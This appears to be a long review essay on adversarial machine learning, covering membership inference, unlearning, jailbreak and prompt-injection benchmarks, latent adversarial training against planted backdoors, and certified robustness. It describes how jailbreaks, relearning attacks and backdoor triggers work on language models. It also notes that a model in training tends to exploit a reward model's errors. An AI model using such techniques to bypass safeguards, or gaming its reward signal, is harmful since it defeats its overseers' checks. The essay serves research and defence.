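A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped break many of the image defences, have also applied this rule to other parts of machine-learning security. The rule has worked well in privacy research, where the attacker's guess is either right or wrong, but has been much harder to apply to language models.

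### Finding the people a model exposes

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record, such as a patient's file, tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, a positive answer reveals that the patient has that disease.

The simplest attack guesses that any example with a low loss is a member of the training set, because training lowers the loss on the training examples. Researchers used to score such attacks mainly by accuracy, the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this is the wrong measure. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has an accuracy of 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.5, or 50.05%. Another attack that is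 right 50.05% of the time about every person has the same accuracy but is practically useless.

They proposed fixing a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly calls members, and reporting the share of members it correctly identifies. On CIFAR-10 networks, this changed the ranking of the older attacks:

| What the attack relies on | Accuracy | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
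|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Loss compared with a threshold for that example | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Unusual examples only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| The new attack, LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The loss attack fails because an easy photograph gets a low loss whether or not the network trained on it. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, corrects for this. The attacker trains many networks of their own, half of them with the example and half without. For each network, they convert the probability p of the correct class into

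φ = log(p / (1 − p)),

which roughly follows a normal distribution, and fit one curve to each half. They then compare how likely the target network's φ is under the two curves. Suppose φ averages 0 without the example (a probability of 50%) and 3 with it (95%), and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases. If the target network's φ is 3, that value is e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely under the second curve. For an easy photograph the two curves nearly coincide, so the attacker learns little.

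At this score, LiRA correctly identifies about 2,100 of 25,000 members and mistakes 25 of 25,000 non-members for members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) calls this kind of score the usual one, but adds that the standard procedure often requires training too many models to be practical.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, objected that the new score is still an average over the whole dataset. They designed a deliberately bad defence, "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, the attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1/50,000, so the defence passes the test even though it completely exposes that person.

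Real data has the same problem in a milder form. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks to measure the risk to each CIFAR-10 photograph separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members overall but detected the most vulnerable photograph 99.9% of the time. To avoid training thousands of networks for every test, they planted 500 "canaries", examples chosen to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, and then needed only 64 networks. Photographs with random wrong labels often work well as canaries, because a network can learn those labels only by memorising them.

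They then re-tested five defences, choosing suitable canaries for each and adapting the attack where needed. They measured leakage between 2 and more than 50 times higher than on randomly chosen photographs. One defence replaced the network's confidence values with random ones that kept the classes in the same order. This hid the signal LiRA uses, much as gradient masking hides the gradient, but an attack using only the predicted labels identified almost three times as many members.

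Another defence, SELENA, came with a proof that its first stage leaks nothing about an example when someone queries it on that example alone, but the proof did not cover near-duplicates. A network that has memorised a wrong label for one photograph may give a similar photograph the same label, passing the error to the final model. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% of those that could have a duplicate in the training data.

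Aerni and colleagues also found that researchers had compared their defences with weak versions of DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds noise. With enough noise, DP-SGD provably limits what an attacker can learn. Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that the guarantee became meaningless, which let the network reach 91% accuracy. The other defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as this version of DP-SGD.

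These experiments used only CIFAR-10, and LiRA may overstate how well a real attacker would do. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, published in 2026, found the attack less effective when the model's training and the attacker's knowledge were more realistic. The examples it flagged at extremely low false-positive rates also changed considerably from one run to the next. These problems matter for estimating the danger from a real attacker, but less for comparing defences, as long as every defence faces a similarly privileged attacker.

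### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance after someone withdraws their data. Retraining without those examples does this exactly. Developers of language models often want to remove a whole subject instead, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, while keeping the model's other knowledge of biology.

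In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that attacks adapted to the unlearning method recovered most of the capabilities it had supposedly removed, and they question whether unlearning is better than training a model to refuse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, also concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

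The survey also warns that a sufficiently powerful attack can make a model produce information it never learned, because the attack itself supplies the information. The output looks like recovered knowledge, but it doesn't show whether unlearning worked. Image researchers faced a similar problem when a perturbation was large enough to add a new object to the image.

Testing practice has been slow to change. *PrivUn* (2026) criticises three common unlearning benchmarks for considering only attackers who observe a model's outputs, and not those who try to restore the unlearned information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026) compared methods under shared adversarial tests because earlier papers had often used different models, data and measures.

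*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods fail because they mostly change the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper reports better results from changing the minor directions instead. The history of image defences is a good reason to wait for other researchers to attack the method before relying on it.

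### Leaderboards for language models

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Early papers measured success in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. *HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 attack methods and 33 models with one standard evaluation.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built their leaderboard on RobustBench's code, and several of them had worked on RobustBench. They collected 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless requests show whether a model seems safe only because it refuses everything. They standardised how to test defences but did not prescribe which attacks to use, because a good attack may have to be different for each defence.

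In Chao and colleagues' first results, three attacks against Llama-2 succeeded on between 0% and 3% of the harmful requests, and a fourth succeeded on 90%. Testing with only the first three would have made the model look almost perfectly robust. The initial tests of added defences were weaker because they reused prompts designed for the undefended models. The researchers acknowledge that such tests give only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

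Scoring is another difficulty, because someone has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful, whereas an image classifier's answer can be checked against a label. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three experts. A simple rule that looked for certain phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language model agreed 90.7% of the time. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

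*AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents, which use tools such as email and can encounter malicious instructions in what they read. It includes 97 tasks and 629 security tests. An attack's success is easier to define here because an experimenter can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

In the newest shared test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues gave eight open-weight systems the same requests with and without known jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a "Resilience Gap" of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses with the jailbreaks than without them.

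Those three systems are not actually safer under attack, because a real attacker can always send the plain request. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it asks for, or that errors by the automatic judge may explain the result. The judge's error rate was above their target. The headline figure also averages over attacks, whereas RobustBench counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. Nobody adapted the attacks to each system. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret to prevent misuse and to stop developers training on them, while Chao and colleagues published theirs so that others could reproduce the results. Both choices have drawbacks that image researchers rarely had to consider, because misclassifying a picture of a frog does no harm.

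### Where the comparison with images breaks down

In *Position*, a paper at the ICML conference, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that research on attacking and defending language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. They note that the original evaluations of some published safeguards overstated how robust those safeguards were, but they are mainly concerned that better testing habits won't be enough.

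One reason is that nobody has a formal definition of harmful output. Researchers use language models as judges, and these make mistakes. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through the harmful outputs that the judge misses.

Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. With images, the perturbation budget keeps the original label correct. But a language model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Some researchers also let the attacker change the model, which would be pointless for an image classifier because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

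Finally, text is discrete. The gradient predicts the effect of a small step, such as moving a pixel value from 100 to 101, but it is much less reliable for the jump from one word to another. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this weakens one of the old warning signs of a faulty attack. If an image classifier withstands an attack that can change the image without limit, the attack is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when they can change the text without limit, so their failure reveals little about the defence.

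Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, but they cite evidence from 2024. Agents have since designed stronger attacks in *Claudini*, which suggests that finding them may be becoming less of an obstacle. Progress there would not help with defining harm or limiting the attacker.

The difficulties vary between fields. In membership inference, it is unclear what counts as part of a language model's training data. A model may know the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having trained on the novels. Retraining a large model without one text, to see what difference it makes, is also far too expensive. Rando and colleagues do not list unbounded attacks or difficult searches as problems for membership inference.

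### Four objections and a proposal

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. The first is that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. This view assumes researchers can learn from real attacks without measuring success precisely. Rando and colleagues partly agree, since demonstrating a serious vulnerability can be valuable even when nobody can quantify the harm.

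Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and need not answer every input correctly. That would be true if a defender could recognise the forbidden information in any form, but Rando and colleagues doubt this is possible because the same knowledge can be expressed in so many ways.

A third view is that several layers of protection can make failures rare enough. This assumes that rare failures are tolerable and that the layers keep working once attackers understand them. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that outsiders can't test them properly when they are complicated and secret.

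The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true for typical attacks, but say that most models still fail in the worst case. Their argument depends on the worst case being the right standard. It probably is for a capability that could cause a catastrophe, but if the failure is an occasional rude reply, lowering the failure rate is progress.

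Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study smaller problems with measurable answers, preferably on open models that anyone can test. They propose training a model to reveal a key only when the user enters a secret phrase. The experimenter then knows that a successful input exists, and can check without a judge whether an attack has found the key. They also suggest testing for one narrow kind of output, such as slurs, instead of combining toxicity, copyright and dangerous knowledge in one score.

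Schwinn and colleagues assume that attacks are weak mainly because the search algorithms are, and that better ones will carry over from simple tasks to real ones. They admit that the image research gives reasons for doubt, since defences that worked against small perturbations often failed against changes of colour or weather. They also note that language may give defenders new options. Detectors for adversarial images mostly failed, but classifiers that read a language model's inputs and outputs have had strong results, which a researcher who studied only the hidden-key problem might never have discovered.

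### Advice to alignment researchers

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers not to choose a problem that contains the adversarial-example problem, because they were "going to lose." Solving such a problem would also mean solving adversarial examples, which more than 9,000 papers had failed to do.

The logic is sound, but it applies only to alignment methods that need a model to withstand every possible input. It also assumes that the difficulty with images carries over to other kinds of input. Adam Gleave, of the safety organisation FAR.AI, asked whether text might be easier to defend. Carlini agreed that it might, because a prompt has far fewer possible values than an image with a million continuous values. He was more concerned that nobody would know whether a defence had worked. He knew how to check this for images, but thought nobody could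 do it for a language model.

Gleave and others in AI safety have favoured alignment methods that still work when some of their parts are vulnerable. Many proposals use one model to train or check another. For example, a reward model may score the answers of a model in training, which then learns to produce whatever scores well. If the reward model has exploitable errors, the model in training will tend to learn answers that exploit them, even if nobody intends an attack.

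A fault-tolerant method would reduce this pressure. Developers could avoid training against a tool they need for checking, limit what the main model can learn about the tool, and use several different checks so that one failure does not ruin the whole system. The case for this approach depends on vulnerabilities persisting as models become more capable. There is some evidence for that in Go, where researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman program in 97% of games. Several checks protect the system only if they do not all fail on the same input, but adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

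## Training methods and proofs that found other uses

Researchers have used adversarial training for purposes other than defence, for example by attacking without labels or by changing a network's internal values instead of its input. Others have worked on proofs that no harmful change exists, and now test these methods on networks for aircraft and power grids.

### Learning from unlabelled images

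An ordinary attack needs the correct label, because it raises the loss for that label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement. Their attack looks for the change r that most alters the network's current prediction, whatever that prediction is:

maximise over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε: D[p(y | x), p(y | x + r)].

Here p(y | x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) adds this worst-case D to the training loss for both labelled and unlabelled images. The few labelled images define the classes, and the penalty makes the network predict similar probabilities for similar images, which spreads the labels to unlabelled images near the labelled ones.

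Miyato and colleagues start the search a tiny step from the image in a random direction, because D is at its minimum of zero at the image itself and its gradient there is also zero. They then compute the gradient at the new point. If D curves upward 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, a random step with equal parts of both gives a gradient with 100 parts of the first to one of the second. A single step was enough in their experiments, which kept the computation to at most three times that of ordinary training.

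*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled photographs. The error rate was 14.87% with worst-case changes and 18.56% with random ones. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the error rates were 1.36% and 6.81%. The method also cut the error from 6.67% to 5.81% when every CIFAR-10 photograph had a label.

Other researchers were already training networks to give consistent answers under random noise, so adversarial examples research contributed only the choice of direction for the perturbation. Consistency is still central to learning with few labels. *Multimodal Deep Generative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Imbalance* (2026) describes most recent methods as based on it and cites VAT among them, and *SuperCM* (2025) explains VAT as background. Researchers now seem to use VAT more as a reference point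 than as their first choice of method.

### Higher accuracy from attacked images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blamed much of this loss on batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 1, which fits neither kind. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds but gives each its own normalisation layers. The two kinds share all other parameters, and the layers for attacked images are not needed after training.

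AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the previous record holder, from 84.5% to 85.2%. A larger version reached 85.5%, a record for training without extra data. Accuracy rose more on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but unusually difficult photographs, from 37.7% to 44.7%.

The separate layers account for only part of AdvProp's gain. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% on ImageNet when Xie and colleagues trained it on the same mixture with ordinary normalisation. They suggest that their large network and small perturbations had reduced the mismatch. The layers mattered more for ResNets, an older family of networks. Mixed training without them lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8.

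The method also takes a lot of compute. With five attack steps, each update takes about seven passes through the network instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reduced the compute needed, but there is little sign that the leading image models of 2025 and 2026 use either version.

### Robust networks as a starting point

Many image projects start from a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a smaller dataset. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared ordinary and robustly trained starting networks on 12 datasets. They either froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features, or retrained the whole network. These are five of the results, in per cent:

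| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |

The robust network had the higher average on all 12 datasets when the networks were frozen, though sometimes only slightly. With retraining, it was ahead on nine, mostly by about a point or less.

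This was surprising because the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, and earlier work had found that more accurate ImageNet networks transfer better. Robustness and ImageNet accuracy both turned out to help. In one architecture, the robust network scored 56.78% on ImageNet and the ordinary one 73.66%, but after retraining on CIFAR-10, the robust one scored 97.27% and the ordinary one 96.08%. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better.

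The biggest gains came on the two CIFAR datasets, whose tiny images have to be enlarged before an ImageNet network can use them. Salman and colleagues suspect that robust training keeps the coarse features these images need but removes the fine detail that other tasks depend on. The best training budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were 3 and 1, roughly ten times those for most other datasets. When the team shrank every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels, the differences between datasets largely disappeared. Anyone using this method therefore has to choose the budget for the task, which may mean training several robust networks.

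Researchers also hope that robustness itself will transfer, so that developers need to do adversarial training only once. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) transferred some robustness from ImageNet to CIFAR, though less than direct adversarial training gave. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified relative of language models. After adversarial pretraining, a deep enough model approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks of the same family, given only clean examples. Ordinary pretraining does not achieve this even with unlimited data. The tasks are idealised, so the result provides little evidence yet about practical networks.

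### Attacks on a language model's internal values

Gradients are a poor guide to changing words, but a language model's internal values are continuous, so PGD works on them directly. Latent adversarial training attacks these values during training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts: f turns the prompt x into internal values, and g turns those values into an answer. For each prompt they have a harmless answer y and a harmful one ỹ. The attack and the training step pull in opposite directions:

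attack: minimise over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

training: minimise over θ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

One jailbreak supplies the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it worked 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after further training to refuse, and 6.8% when the team added latent attacks and attacks on the word embeddings. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. An earlier defence searched for adversarial text throughout training. On Llama 2, the new method matched or beat it on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

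The method also helped against backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model misbehave. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with planted backdoors without using the triggers. For one model, an automatic judge scored the responses to the trigger at −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 with latent attacks. Ordinary training fails here because it never produces the behaviour it is meant to remove, while a latent attack can produce that behaviour even when the trigger is unknown.

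The gains in unlearning were smaller. After the team removed knowledge of biology and hacking, up to 20 training steps on two examples restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance. When the team used latent attacks during unlearning, the same retraining restored 59.9%.

All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the results depended on careful tuning, and the team still found jailbreaks by hand. None of the standard attacks in the evaluation was designed for this defence. Researchers still use the method, though. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements it with 16 PGD steps per update, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to personality statements, with attacks that push the model to agree with undesirable ones.

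Sharpness-aware minimisation looks like the next step in this series, because it perturbs the parameters:

min over θ of [ max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e) ].

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, which tends to improve accuracy on new data. It shares a min-max form with adversarial training, but this is weak evidence that it came from there, because min-max problems are much older. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) say they were motivated by "prior work connecting the geometry of the loss landscape and generalization". It would therefore be wrong to credit adversarial examples with the method's success. Research on the method continues, for example in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026).

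### A distance that no attack can beat

While attacks can only give an upper limit on robustness, randomised smoothing gives a lower limit that holds against every possible attack. It starts with any classifier f, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and takes the most common answer over many noisy copies. If f gives that answer with probability p, no change with an ℓ2 size below

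R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of it, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or 0.64. The image has to move that far before half of the copies cross over. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the same radius is safe for a boundary of any shape.

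In practice p has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, at 99.9% confidence one can conclude only that p is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of size up to 0.5, when no other method could give useful proofs on a dataset that large. The guarantee is strong but covers only very small changes. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, moves each value by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

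The idea behind smoothing came from privacy research. Differential privacy adds noise so that one person's record can barely change the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to small changes in an image, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits them with popularising smoothing. If no allowed change can multiply or divide any class's probability by more than 1.5, a class with a probability of 80% keeps at least 53% and remains the prediction. Cohen and colleagues replaced this kind of guarantee with the tightest possible one for Gaussian noise.

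### Verifying a network

Verification tools try to determine whether every input in a given region leads to an acceptable output from the network itself, without added noise. They calculate bounds on each internal value in turn. Suppose a value z lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term can reach 1, so the simplest calculation gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. If the tool considers positive and negative z separately, one term is zero in each case and the bound drops to 1. Enough splitting makes the bounds exact, but n splits of this kind can produce 2ⁿ cases. The best tools therefore combine tighter bounds with careful choices about what to split.

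Researchers have compared these tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and 13 tools took part in 2026. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and the rest with counterexamples. Vibecheck, whose author had AI write the code, came second and settled 3,108.

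Many of the verification problems have nothing to do with attackers. One long-standing set involves checking whether 45 small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions ever give the wrong kind of advice. Others concern wear in aircraft parts, power flow in electricity grids and the stability of a drone's controller. Verification is therefore one of the clearer examples of a use beyond robust image classification, although it also owes much to older work on proving software correct.

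The proofs still lag far behind the networks people use. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, and its vision transformers have only two or three layers. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a network trained to be easy to verify had 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% proven robust accuracy. The RobustBench leader has 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but nobody has proved that figure. Even on these fairly small networks, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

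A proof can also be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why smoothness takes so many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved something about all models of a given size. Take n training examples with d input values each and labels that are partly random. If a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the randomness should allow, its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is at least roughly

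√(nd / p).

The proof assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that in many dimensions a smooth function is almost constant over nearly all inputs. The chance that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is therefore around e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², so L has to be at least about √(nd/p).

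CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. A model with 50,000 parameters might be able to fit every label, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about √3,072, or 55. Lowering the constant to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Photographs also vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 for photographs of one class, and with that number a million parameters might be enough.

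The law predicts that a model needs many more parameters to fit its data smoothly than just to fit it. This agrees with the adversarial training experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which small networks failed, and offers one reason why very large models may be useful. But size alone is not enough, since ordinary networks with enough parameters are still fragile. The law does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise in its training data.

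Mathematicians are still removing assumptions from the law of robustness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers other kinds of data. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers two-layer networks whose weights can be any size, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) covers classifiers.

### Perturbations that were meant to protect artists

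If defences against adversarial perturbations so often fail, the perturbations might protect people from unwanted uses of AI. An artist could add one to a picture before publishing it, so that an image generator trained on the picture would fail to learn the artist's style. Glaze, released in 2023, is the best-known tool of this kind. *My Art My Choice* (2023) proposed another as a stopgap until regulation caught up. That tool let artists choose how strongly to alter their work.

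In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular protection tools with millions of combined downloads. Simple, widely available techniques, such as enlarging the image with upscaling software, greatly weakened the protection. After a user study in which people judged the resulting imitations, the team concluded that imitators could easily bypass every existing tool.

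Upscaling works here, while similar tricks fail to protect classifiers, because whoever acts last has the advantage. An attacker who knows that a classifier cleans its inputs can design a perturbation that survives the cleaning. An artist has to choose the perturbation before publishing, and an imitator can then try one cleaning method after another on a saved copy. A better tool can protect the artist's next picture, but not copies people have already saved.

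## How the field published, criticised itself and spent its effort

Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, and its length shows how much work the field attracted:

| Date | Papers | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | More than 1,000 | Carlini's list |
| About 2024 | More than 9,000 | Carlini's figure for ten years of work |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | Carlini's list when updates stopped |
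| September 2026 | 2,806 more | A continuation by Waseda University |

The first figure comes from a reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, and the second from his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Waseda University's *New pages* announced the continuation of Carlini's list, in which a program trained on his entries picks out new papers. Waseda's count averages about 244 papers a month. Carlini's list grew by at most 181 a month on average between late 2019 and September 2025, so there is no sign that researchers published less once attention moved to language models.

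The subjects have changed, though. Some of the papers from August 2026 describe attacks that hijack robots with a sheet of paper, plant documents for a language model to retrieve, or jailbreak video generators. The list also includes Elimadi's study of superposition, so the count covers spillovers into other research as well as work on the field's stated goal.

Most of the older papers may not have tried to solve the problem of adversarial examples. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 possible defence papers among just over 10,000 that seemed to concern adversarial examples. That is about one in six, even though they set their filter to include doubtful cases. Carlini's remark that 9,000 papers had failed to solve the problem therefore overstates how much of the effort went into solving it.

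Defences made up a larger share of papers at the leading conferences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers published at six top venues over three years. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision venues.

### Why one problem took up so much of the work

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rules in well over fifty defence papers. Under these rules, the attacker starts from a random image in the data and must stay within a perturbation budget.

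These rules fit on one line, and testing a defence under them takes little compute. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and as Carlini put it in his talk, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Each test produces a single percentage, so anyone can rank a new defence against the old ones. Gilmer and colleagues disliked the rules but thought the number of papers showed how much a measurable game helps other people join in.

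Computing a defence's exact worst-case performance is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general, so researchers reported the percentage it scored against whichever attack they ran. These percentages could be too high, and by July 2018 three re-evaluations had already shown that 18 defences were weaker than reported.

Image experiments also dominated conferences outside computer vision. The 2021 survey found that most papers at machine-learning venues still tested their methods on vision models. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where real attackers are already active.

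Some people worried about this concentration early on. Evans (2018) told a security workshop that the prevailing definitions of an adversarial example were probably not the right ones. In slides for a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared three years of progress in image generation with six years of work on adversarial examples and called the latter "less impressive".

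### A field that attacked its own papers

Researchers regularly published attacks on named papers by their peers. By 2025 they had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences, according to Carlini and colleagues. Breaking one more defence no longer counted as a research contribution, so researchers looked for a failure that many defences shared and re-tested around ten at a time. The papers were better as a result, but researchers had little reason to check a single weak defence if breaking it would teach nothing new.

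Several people who had built defences joined the critics. Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training had survived re-testing, helped write the 2019 guide to evaluation and the study by Tramèr and colleagues that broke thirteen defences. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped make small perturbations the standard problem, also co-wrote the guide, as well as the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. He disagreed with parts of the critique, and his co-authors included his objections in it.

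Other habits spread only partly. About half of the 88 security papers came with public code, and the *AutoAdvExBench* team could run the code from fewer than a quarter of the defence papers they tried. Testing a defence with an attack designed for it had become normal by 2020, but most researchers did it badly. Carlini gave three reasons for this in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), a blog post about the thirteen defences.

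Good evaluations are difficult, especially for people without a background in security, and too few reviewers can recognise a bad one. Researchers were submitting between 50 and 100 defences to each of the three main machine-learning conferences. If half of all reviewers could spot a bad evaluation and each paper had three reviewers, one paper in eight would have no reviewer able to spot it, or about nine papers out of 75.

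The third reason is that authors gain nothing by testing their own work hard. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences seldom accept. Strong attacks take time, and few people will spend that time when a successful attack would lose them a publication. Carlini did not accuse anyone of cheating, but he did complain that reviewers rejected defences with modest claims, such as protection against a more limited attacker, and so encouraged claims too broad to be true.

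Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They think the broken defences have made reviewers so suspicious that a new defence has to be almost perfect, which discourages people from working on defences at all. The two complaints are compatible, because reviewers who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one will accept some broken defences and reject some useful ones.

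According to Eykholt and colleagues, attack papers have had an easier time. They cite a 2023 attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. It assumes the attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detector's parameters. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker needs to know roughly 30% of the hospital's access requests for the week, or about 24,700, while a typical doctor sees about 140 patients in seven working days. Information from colleagues would hardly make up the difference.

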